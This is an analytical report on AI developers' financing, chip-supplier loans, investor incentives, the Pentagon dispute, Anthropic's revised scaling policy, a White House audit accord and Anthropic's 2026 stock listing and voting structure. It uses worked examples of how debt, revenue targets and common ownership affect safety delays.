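Broadcom works with Google on its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for a quarterly fee. Anthropic filed the loan agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreement's terms.

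If the subsidiary owes Broadcom $1 billion in rent, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later, instead of cash. Broadcom has then supplied the chips and lent Anthropic the rent for them. The agreement rules out using the notes to raise cash, so Anthropic cannot spend this loan on salaries or safety research.

Interest is 9% a year, and is added to the debt each quarter instead of being paid in cash. If the $1 billion note stayed unpaid for five years, Anthropic would owe $1.56 billion. A note of the same size issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carries 13% interest and would grow to $1.90 billion over five years. Anthropic must eventually repay the notes unless they convert into its shares, in which case Broadcom will have received part of the company in exchange for the use of its chips.

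Broadcom gains a customer for chips that few companies could afford, and Anthropic can use the chips before it has earned the money to pay for them. Anthropic told investors that it did not expect to sell any notes before its stock market listing. It also warned them of "potential conflicts of interest", since the same company supplies its hardware and finances it.

In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account to protect Broadcom, and it may have to add more. Certain defaults could also make a large part of the lease payable at once, according to KSL, and would limit Anthropic's ability to cover those payments with notes. The loans would therefore be less useful to Anthropic if it were in serious trouble.

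Banks and investment firms have also become involved. In October 2026, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom receives cash for the chips but also supports their resale value, up to the amount of the most senior loans. capefearadvisors reports that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by an earlier company of this kind. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the losses would extend well beyond its own shareholders.

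### What releases the instalments

Amazon said it would invest its second instalment in OpenAI "in the coming months when certain conditions are met" (Amazon). It can buy the shares at any time, but two events would oblige it to. GeekWire found that one is a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition Amazon redacted. The other is a stock market listing. Once OpenAI files confidentially and notifies Amazon, Amazon must buy the shares by the later of four weeks after the notice and five business days after OpenAI publishes its prospectus. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 but had published no prospectus by mid-November, so a listing had not yet forced Amazon to pay.

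Amazon's obligation ends on 31 December 2028, or earlier if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI ends. That agreement is private, so outsiders cannot tell how easily Amazon could end the obligation early. Up to $35 billion of OpenAI's funding therefore depends on a stock market listing before 2029, an undisclosed milestone, or Amazon's willingness to invest without either.

*Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes) reported before the deal that AGI might be one of the conditions. Altman seemed to deny this when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But his statement doesn't rule out a deal that starts paying when OpenAI reaches AGI. If the secret milestone is AGI, OpenAI has a financial reason to declare it early, as it did under Microsoft's old revenue share.

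Anthropic's exhibits are more informative, but the company redacted the most relevant numbers. Rijo lists the redacted items as the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's, chip prices and several prices at which loans convert into shares. US securities rules allow a company to omit information that it treats as confidential and that is not material to investors.

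Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets, but if it misses one, Google can defer the funding linked to that target. By 30 June Anthropic had not drawn any of the later funding, which it can request until December 2030. Broadcom set a looser condition for extra TPU capacity from 2027, which Particle News describes as Anthropic's "continued commercial performance". A long delay could therefore reduce both Anthropic's funding and its supply of chips.

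Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can take repayment by withholding money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This would give Amazon strong leverage over a developer in distress, but it has little reason to want repayment now because the loans can convert into shares worth far more. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that on 30 September Anthropic valued the loans at $130.5 billion and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion.

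### What Anthropic pays to sell through the clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers. Anthropic signs contracts directly with many of these customers and pays the cloud company a fee. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reports that Anthropic pays such fees on nearly half of its sales. Those sales would have been about $8 billion in the first half of 2026.

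These fees work much like Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. For example, if the fee were 20% and a safety delay cost Anthropic $10 billion in sales, half of them through the three cloud companies, those companies would together lose $1 billion in fees, although they would also avoid some costs.

Amazon has much more at stake as an investor. It valued its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in September, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so a disaster that cut this value by a tenth would cost it about $24 billion. That gives Amazon a strong reason to want safe models, but also a reason to dislike any delay that makes other investors doubt Anthropic's growth, which would also reduce the value of its holdings.

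### How debt can reward a gamble

Shareholders keep whatever is left after a company pays its creditors. If the company cannot pay, they lose their shares but usually owe nothing more. Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that shareholders may therefore prefer a risky plan even if it is worth less overall than a safer one.

Suppose Alder owes $100 billion. A cautious plan, with time for safety testing, is certain to bring in $90 billion. A fast plan has an equal chance of bringing in $150 billion or $10 billion.

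| Average payout | Cautious plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors | $90 billion | $55 billion |
| Shareholders | $0 | $25 billion |
| Total | $90 billion | $80 billion |

Shareholders get nothing under the cautious plan, because the creditors take everything. Under the fast plan, shareholders have an even chance of receiving the $50 billion left after Alder pays its debts, and if the plan fails, the creditors bear the loss. Shareholders therefore choose the fast plan, although it is worth $10 billion less on average.

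Without any debt, shareholders would choose the cautious plan, which would give them $90 billion rather than the other plan's average of $80 billion. The two plans are equally attractive to them if Alder owes $30 billion, or if it owes the full $100 billion but has $70 billion in the bank. With more cash than that, they prefer the cautious plan again, so their choice depends on Alder's debt minus its cash.

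Jensen and Meckling pointed out that lenders know about this problem and ask for higher interest or for restrictions on what the borrower does. Broadcom's restricted account is one such protection. The 13% rate compensates Broadcom for lending in a breach period, but it also increases Anthropic's debt when the company may already be weak, which could make a gamble more tempting.

The creditors in these deals are often shareholders too. If Birch held all of Alder's debt and 12% of its shares, it would receive $90 billion from the cautious plan and an average of $58 billion from the fast one, so it would oppose the fast plan. Supplier financing could therefore help safety if the supplier has some influence over the decision. But debt gives Birch no reason to prevent harm that falls entirely on the public.

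Shareholders can ignore part of a disaster even if the company has no debt, because the victims bear any damage beyond what the company owns and has insured. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus lists this risk: a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, is able to cover.

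### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to gamble

Anthropic does not look like the indebted company in the example. Even if it sold nothing in the twelve months after September 2026, the $131 billion it had on hand would cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in that time and leave about $60 billion for salaries and other costs.

Anthropic also makes money by some measures. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026) gives its second-quarter operating income as $974 million. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of this came from changes in the value of its financing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion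 First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). When Anthropic's value rises, the shares that Amazon can claim are worth more, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss.

Anthropic's shareholders also have a great deal to lose, since investors valued the company at $965 billion in its last private funding round. The shareholders in the example, by contrast, favor the gamble because caution would leave them with nothing.

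Anthropic owes less than the $900.9 billion in total commitments suggests. AIStockWire notes that the figure includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that had not started by 30 September. Anthropic can end some of these leases, and others depend on conditions such as the landlord obtaining financing or permits. Sean also points out that Anthropic pays the three big cloud companies only as they deliver capacity. With a bank loan, by contrast, the borrower has already received the money.

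AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable amount includes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can end those three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can also cancel parts of Microsoft's contract if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity.

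Anthropic has more freedom with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, which it has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The right to cancel would help Anthropic in a long slump, but hardly at all if it delayed a model for three months over safety concerns. If it gave notice when the delay began, it would still pay roughly $9.3 billion during the notice period, at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, and would lose the computers just as it was ready to release the model.

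The model would fit Anthropic better if demand fell for a long time. By June 2026 customers had contracts to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services, Kahn reports. Anthropic's sales have grown faster than its computing costs, which went from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. Because much of that cost is fixed, the ratio would rise quickly if revenue dropped. A few years of weak sales could use up the cash that now lets Anthropic afford to be cautious.

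Less is known about OpenAI. Its 2025 costs were more than twice its revenue, and it has signed more computing contracts than Anthropic, including about $300 billion with Oracle for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, including the $250 billion Azure deal, so OpenAI may or may not be able to reduce these bills fairly easily. OpenAI's shareholders also have a lot to lose, since the company was valued at $852 billion in May 2026. OpenAI probably has a weaker financial cushion than Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether it is near the point where gambling becomes worthwhile without knowing its current cash and profits.

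### What a revenue target does to a delay

A revenue target can discourage a company from delaying a model release even if the company has no trouble paying its debts. Suppose Birch will give Alder $10 billion if Alder's revenue over the previous twelve months is at least $45 billion. Alder expects $48 billion if it releases its new model on time, and each month of delay costs it $1.5 billion in sales.

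| Delay | Revenue over 12 months | Birch's $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $48 billion | Available |
| Two months | $45 billion | Available |
| Three months | $43.5 billion | Birch can defer it |

Alder loses $1.5 billion in sales in each of the first two months. In the third, it loses another $1.5 billion in sales and can no longer get the $10 billion. Borrowing $10 billion elsewhere for a year at 9% would add $0.9 billion to the cost of the third month. If nobody else will lend to it, Alder may have to miss payments or cut its research. Alder's managers will therefore be tempted to finish a three-month repair in two.

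The lost sales also keep the twelve-month total lower after the release, so Alder might have to wait several more months to qualify, unless the new model sells better than expected.

This matters only to a developer close to its target. If Alder's revenue were $80 billion, it could delay for a year and still qualify. Anthropic was probably comfortable in 2026, since it earned more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. But Google's funding runs until the end of 2030, and the later targets may be much higher.

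Amazon's capacity milestones for Anthropic are less of a problem because they do not depend on sales. If Anthropic held back a model while Amazon kept installing chips, the next $5 billion would still become available. Anthropic would have to pay for the new capacity, though, so the pressure to sell would come later.

The listing condition in Amazon's deal with OpenAI could either weaken or strengthen safety. A company that wants to sell shares to the public benefits from fast growth, which a new model can provide. It also needs to avoid a scandal in the months before the sale, which may make its managers more careful.

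### Whether a safety delay excuses payment

No published account of these contracts mentions a term that lets a developer pay later, or remain eligible for a milestone payment, if it delays a model for safety reasons. Zinner reports that the minimum payments to Google and Amazon are subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions", and the redacted passages could contain others. But the publicly known exits apply when a supplier fails to deliver or breaches the contract, so they would not release Anthropic from paying if it found that its own model was dangerous.

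A safety exception need not cost a supplier much. If Anthropic paid Amazon's $110 billion minimum evenly over ten years, it would owe $2.75 billion a quarter. Postponing one quarter's payment for a year at 9% would cost Amazon about $250 million, which Anthropic could pay as interest. A contract with a revenue target could exclude months when a safety committee had halted a release. Suppliers would worry that a developer might invent a safety problem to avoid a bill, so someone outside the developer's management would need to confirm the problem.

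There is a good argument that these deals already help safety. In 2022 OpenAI was negotiating for its next $10 billion while deciding what to release. A developer that has already raised the money and reserved the chips doesn't have to please an investor every few months. If it delays a model, it can use those chips to test and repair it while still selling older models. Anthropic (2026) called its agreement with Google and Broadcom part of a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure".

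This argument is strongest for money that a developer already has. Anthropic has received Google's first $10 billion and Amazon's first $5 billion and has no revenue target left to meet for either. The planned share sale would raise at least $56 billion more before fees at the prices Anthropic proposed. The argument is weaker for later instalments, because a long safety delay could reduce Anthropic's revenue enough for Google to defer its money. Broadcom's notes would let Anthropic put off part of the rent and so save cash during a short delay, but they would add to its debt and become harder to use after a default.

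## Whether investors have supported or opposed safety measures, 2025–2026

Investors lose money if a disaster ruins a developer they have backed, so they have a reason to make developers more careful. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes, and the government retaliated. Anthropic's investors and cloud partners had to decide how strongly to support a restriction that might cost them money. During the same weeks, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

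### How investors could make a developer safer

An accident could cost Amazon and other investors a great deal through lawsuits and lost customers. Some investors also think safety helps sales. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports that one of them, who sat with Dario Amodei at a dinner in 2023, said language models would never succeed if they weren't trustworthy.

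Investors could demand a safety audit before they pay. This condition would be easier to enforce than one about danger itself, because a court can readily check whether an auditor signed a report. Suppose Birch is about to buy $10 billion of shares in Alder and sees a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cut their value by a fifth, an expected loss of $200 million. An audit that catches half of such flaws in time would save Birch $100 million on average, enough to pay for a very thorough one. But the audit would save Birch nothing if the flaw would hurt only people outside the two companies.

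A cloud company could also refuse to run a dangerous model. This threat is weaker against Anthropic, which has several suppliers, than against a developer with only one. A supplier that withheld capacity without a contractual right would breach its contract, which could free Anthropic from its minimum payments. Amazon or Google would risk losing more than $100 billion in promised sales.

People who own shares in Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft have less influence. They can propose resolutions on AI risk at those companies' annual meetings, but such resolutions are usually advisory. Even if Amazon's shareholders passed one and its board agreed, Amazon would have no vote at Anthropic. Venture capital firms' pledges to invest responsibly are similarly weak, because they do not bind a developer unless the firm writes them into a contract.

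Competition weakens all of these incentives. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a company that speeds up by spending less on safety. Its rivals then cut their own safety spending to catch up, and this can continue until winning is barely worthwhile. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that customers or the fear of regulation may make safe AI profitable, but that a race can distort the calculation. An investor in only one developer may dislike the race and still want that developer to go faster.

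### Investors who own several developers

An investor with shares in two competing developers has less to gain from a race between them, because one developer's gain is partly the other's loss. Economists call owning shares in competing companies common ownership. They mostly study how it could harm customers, since companies with the same owners may compete less on price, but it could also make developers less hasty.

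Suppose Alder has a competitor, Cedar. Alder would win business worth $10 billion by skipping three months of safety tests, with $8 billion of it coming from Cedar. Skipping the tests would also raise the expected cost of accidents by $3 billion for Alder and $1 billion for Cedar, because an accident at one developer makes customers distrust the others. Alder would gain $7 billion overall, and Cedar would lose $9 billion.

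If Birch owns 12% of Alder and none of Cedar, it gains $840 million when Alder skips the tests. If it owns 12% of each, it loses $240 million and would rather Alder finished them. If Birch owns a fraction *a* of Alder and *c* of Cedar, it gains 7*a* − 9*c* billion dollars when Alder skips the tests. Birch therefore prefers that Alder finish the tests only if its stake in Cedar is more than about 78% as large as its stake in Alder.

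Actual stakes are less balanced than that. Amazon can normally own up to 12% of Anthropic. Its planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI, most of which it had yet to make, would equal about 6% of OpenAI's May 2026 valuation. Google owns all of Google DeepMind and has held about 14% of Anthropic. The table applies the invented figures for Alder and Cedar to these stakes.

| Investor | Who skips the tests | At whose expense | Investor's gain or loss |
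|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | +$0.3 billion |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic | –$0.7 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | –$8.0 billion |
| Google | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | +$5.7 billion |

Each investor wants the company it has a smaller stake in to be cautious and the company it has a larger stake in to move quickly. If Google told Anthropic to slow down, Anthropic could reasonably suspect Google of trying to hold back a competitor.

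An investor's preference also matters only if the developer's managers take it into account. In the usual theory of common ownership, managers give more weight to shareholders with more control. Let *λ* be the amount Alder's managers would give up to save Cedar one dollar. They finish the tests only if 9*λ* is greater than 7, which means *λ* must be above about 0.78. If Birch controlled Alder completely, *λ* would equal *c*/*a*. If Birch's shares carry no votes and the voting shareholders own nothing in Cedar, *λ* is zero, and Alder skips the tests no matter how much of Cedar belongs to Birch.

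Amazon and Google have little influence over Anthropic, though probably more than none, because they can still advise its managers or refuse to invest again. Their non-voting stock makes it harder for them to insist on either a delay or an early launch.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests how much a common owner with full control might slow AI development. In its model, three competing developers get through the "takeoff period" in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Although the paper does not study common ownership, someone who owned all three developers would want roughly the slower pace. That pace might still be wrong for the public, because the joint payoff leaves out benefits to customers and losses to outsiders. The paper also finds that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common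 rule, so an investor that can influence only one developer can do little to slow the race.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been arguing with the Pentagon since at least early December 2025. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic wanted exceptions for the surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons, but defence officials said these were unnecessary because the law already prohibited those uses.

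On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply-chain risk", and the Pentagon notified Anthropic of the label the following week. US law defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system.

The military contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, Mathews reports. The label threatened much more of that revenue. Hegseth had said that every military contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business, and business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The Pentagon's formal notice was narrower. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a "direct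 part of" military contracts, Fortune (2026) reports.

### What the investors and cloud partners did

Amazon was in an awkward position because it supplied both sides. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when Anthropic came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to Albergotti, who cites two people briefed on the meeting.

Other investors stayed quiet in public, but their silence is hard to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier. Another said Anthropic had asked them not to comment.

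Investors were more active in private. Reuters reported that Amodei discussed the dispute with Jassy and other major investors. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors also approached contacts in the Trump administration. Investors told Anthropic that they supported the company but wanted it to reach an agreement with the Pentagon, and some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials. One person briefed on the matter said, "It's an ego and diplomacy problem."

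This was pressure to settle, but Reuters does not report that any investor asked Anthropic to give up either restriction. Some investors thought Amodei could not give in even if he wanted to, because doing so would alienate employees and the consumers his stance had attracted. Employees' opinions had mattered just as much at OpenAI in 2023, but there they forced the directors to back down.

Few investors spoke publicly under their own names, and those who did disagreed with one another. Mathews interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.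 None of them had influence comparable to Amazon's, and some had invested only indirectly.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Anthropic's major backers Amazon and Nvidia, wrote to the Pentagon to express concern about the label, but the letter did not name Anthropic. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had just signed its own contract for classified work, but its national security policy specialist, Connie LaRossa, said the company was working to have the label removed.

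Microsoft gave Anthropic the clearest public support of any large partner. It sells Claude to its customers and builds it into its own products, including some it supplies to the military. On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) asked the court to accept a brief supporting a temporary block on the label for existing contracts. Microsoft argued that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but its contractors no time. It said contractors would have to find and rebuild every product that included Claude, and could no longer trust that the government would keep accepting a component it had already accepted.

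These arguments are mostly commercial, but Microsoft added that AI "should not be used to conduct domestic mass surveillance" or to let machines "independently start a war". The second limit is narrower than Anthropic's, since an autonomous weapon could kill people without starting a war. Microsoft also said it believed the government respected its position, so its criticism was at most that the government had acted too quickly. Even so, it told a court that it broadly shared Anthropic's concerns, at some risk to its relationship with the Pentagon.

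All three cloud companies kept selling Claude to customers outside the Pentagon, according to QOSHE's *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026), a copy of an article from The Hill. This helped Anthropic a great deal by confining the damage to its military work. Amazon also helped defence customers replace Claude with alternatives on Amazon's cloud, so it could keep the Pentagon's business whichever model the Pentagon used.

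The cloud companies showed that they could withdraw a model from a group of customers within days when the government banned it, after a dispute over restrictions that Anthropic had kept on ethical and safety grounds. An investor that is also a supplier may have to consider a customer who wants fewer safeguards, and whose business may matter more to it than the developer's goodwill.

Anthropic kept both restrictions, which fits the view that its investors could not dictate such decisions. But the company's growth soon made the outcome easier for them to accept. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic's annualized revenue reached about $19 billion, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier. The company's valuation later rose from $380 billion to $965 billion. If Anthropic had lost half its business customers over the restrictions, the investors who complained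 about its diplomacy might have asked for more than a change of tone.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

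### Anthropic's pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, three days before Trump's order, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it had used since 2023 to manage catastrophic risks. The original policy set capability levels and described the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

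The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, but described the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It will publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change, including that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had shifted their attention to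 competitiveness and growth.

The third reason was that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easier requirements for its higher levels, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

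Competition was also part of the argument. PC Gamer quotes the policy's warning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Neither Kaplan nor Anthropic's announcement attributed the decision to investors, but this is poor evidence that no investor asked for it, because a company would be unlikely to mention such a request in public. Investors stood to benefit, since a pause could have eliminated most of Anthropic's growth, and the company raised $30 billion at around that time. But Anthropic's managers had the same commercial interest and could have acted on it without being asked, so the timing is poor evidence that an investor requested the change.

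Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon in the same week, so it was evidently not abandoning every commitment that might cost it money. It may have kept its two military restrictions because they put less at risk. They threatened at least 1% of revenue, while a long pause could have put Anthropic permanently behind its competitors.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would release a model whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He nevertheless thought it more honest to withdraw the commitments openly than to break them quietly later. Under the old policy, a cautious investor could have signed a contract that made an instalment of funding depend on Anthropic keeping its promise to pause. Such a contract is harder to write now that the promise has been replaced by a goal the company is free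 to miss.

### Audits by contract and audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding". Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

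Meta, one of the companies that would have to follow the accord, shaped it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Two of the largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore not made the promises that those developers made, although both also build their own models.

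In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had argued with Amodei about Claude, is a vice chair of the government task force that agreed the dates.

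An investor could write a stronger requirement into a contract. The table compares the accord with a hypothetical term under which Birch pays Alder its next $10 billion only after a satisfactory audit.

| | White House accord | Birch's contract with Alder |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's controls work | Whatever the two companies agree, including a particular model |
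| Who receives the report | A committee of the developer's board | Birch as well as Alder's board |
| Deadline | For hiring the auditor, but not for finishing | The date when Alder needs the money |
| If the audit goes badly | No set penalty | Birch can keep its $10 billion |
| Who can drop the requirement | The developer, since it is voluntary | Birch, with or without a good reason |

The contract has a clear penalty, which the accord lacks. But the last row shows a serious weakness, because Birch would waive the audit if it stood to gain from an early release, as it did in the earlier example where a launch a week after the failed safety test earned it $360 million. A law requiring audits could protect people who have no contract with either company. The accord's signatories left this possibility open, writing that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

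An audit report would also give Birch information about Alder's unreleased models. This matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with the developers they finance. Alder could let the auditor tell Birch only whether Alder had passed, but then Birch would have to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence.

Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers get access to all or nearly all of the text and publish their assessment. Anthropic chooses them, but they must be free of major conflicts of interest. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said its current models did not yet require such a review, although it was already running trials.

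Google or Amazon could ask that its later instalments to Anthropic also depend on a satisfactory report from the auditor Anthropic has promised to hire. This would add a financial penalty to the accord without a new law. Billions of dollars would then depend on the report, so Anthropic should not be able to choose a lenient auditor or replace a strict one without the investor's agreement.

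## Anthropic's stock market listing and control of the company, 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company had expected a price of $70 to $78 and increased the sale from 825 million shares to 980 million, worth $81 billion. The buyers received a claim on Anthropic's profits but very little say over its decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the directors, and the seven founders control most other votes. The founders and employees together can reportedly overrule the trust.

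### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. "General votes" in the table means votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | One per share, but only 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
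| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust, which has one share | Elects and removes the majority of directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, which has one share | 50.1% of general votes, including elections of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |

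Accounts of the final prospectus, which Anthropic filed on 19 November, report a higher price and more shares but no change to these votes.

Many technology companies give their founders extra votes. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic's structure is unusual because the founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, a little under 2% of those outstanding. Dario Amodei's stake is one of the smallest of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

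The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. With ordinary shares, they would have had to choose between keeping that promise and keeping control. The Class F share removes the conflict, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing new stock. But it also means the people with the most votes could eventually have little money at risk if they use those votes badly.

### Who wins three decisions

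The trust alone chooses the majority of the board. By April 2026 it had elected four of the seven directors: Anthropic president and co-founder Daniela Amodei, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The founders and the public have no vote if the trustees want to replace one of the four.

Shareholders also could not add seats to outnumber the trust's directors, at least under the charter Anthropic had before it listed. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that changing the number of directors required the trust's consent, unless the trust elected at least half of any new ones. Adding four seats without that consent would therefore have given the trust at least six of eleven directors.

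The founders choose the other directors. Even if every Class A share voted against their candidate, the founders' company would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. That company's seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that four of them can decide how to use the company's share, because the decision needs only a majority. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, but *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

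If no majority of the founders agrees, the votes of the Class F share are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. For example, if the public favours a candidate by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% divides the same way and the public's choice wins. Such deadlocks will probably be rare while the group has seven members, because a yes-or-no vote among seven always produces a majority unless somebody abstains.

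The founders may also have more influence over the full board than their power to elect three directors gives them. If the board has not changed since April, a founder holds one of the trust's four seats. She and those three directors would form a four-person majority, though the trustees could end that majority by replacing her.

Less is public about changing the trust's powers than about any other decision. Under the 2024 certificate of incorporation, shareholders could change them through separate votes of the founders and two groups of investors, or with 85% of all voting shares. But investors normally exchange their preferred stock for common stock when a company lists, so the separate votes are very unlikely to have survived in that form. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. This fits the description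 of Class E, whose holders vote on only a few matters and would have little use for the shares otherwise.

If he is right, the founders and employees can change the trust only if both groups agree, so either group can protect it by refusing. The public's votes seem to make no difference.

| Decision | Who can win | Who can block | After the Class F share ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing the majority of directors | The trust | No shareholder | The trust |
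| Electing the other directors | Any four of the seven founders | No outside shareholder, unless the founders are deadlocked | Class A shareholders |
| Changing the trust's powers | Reportedly the founders and employees together | Either the founders or the employees | Unclear |

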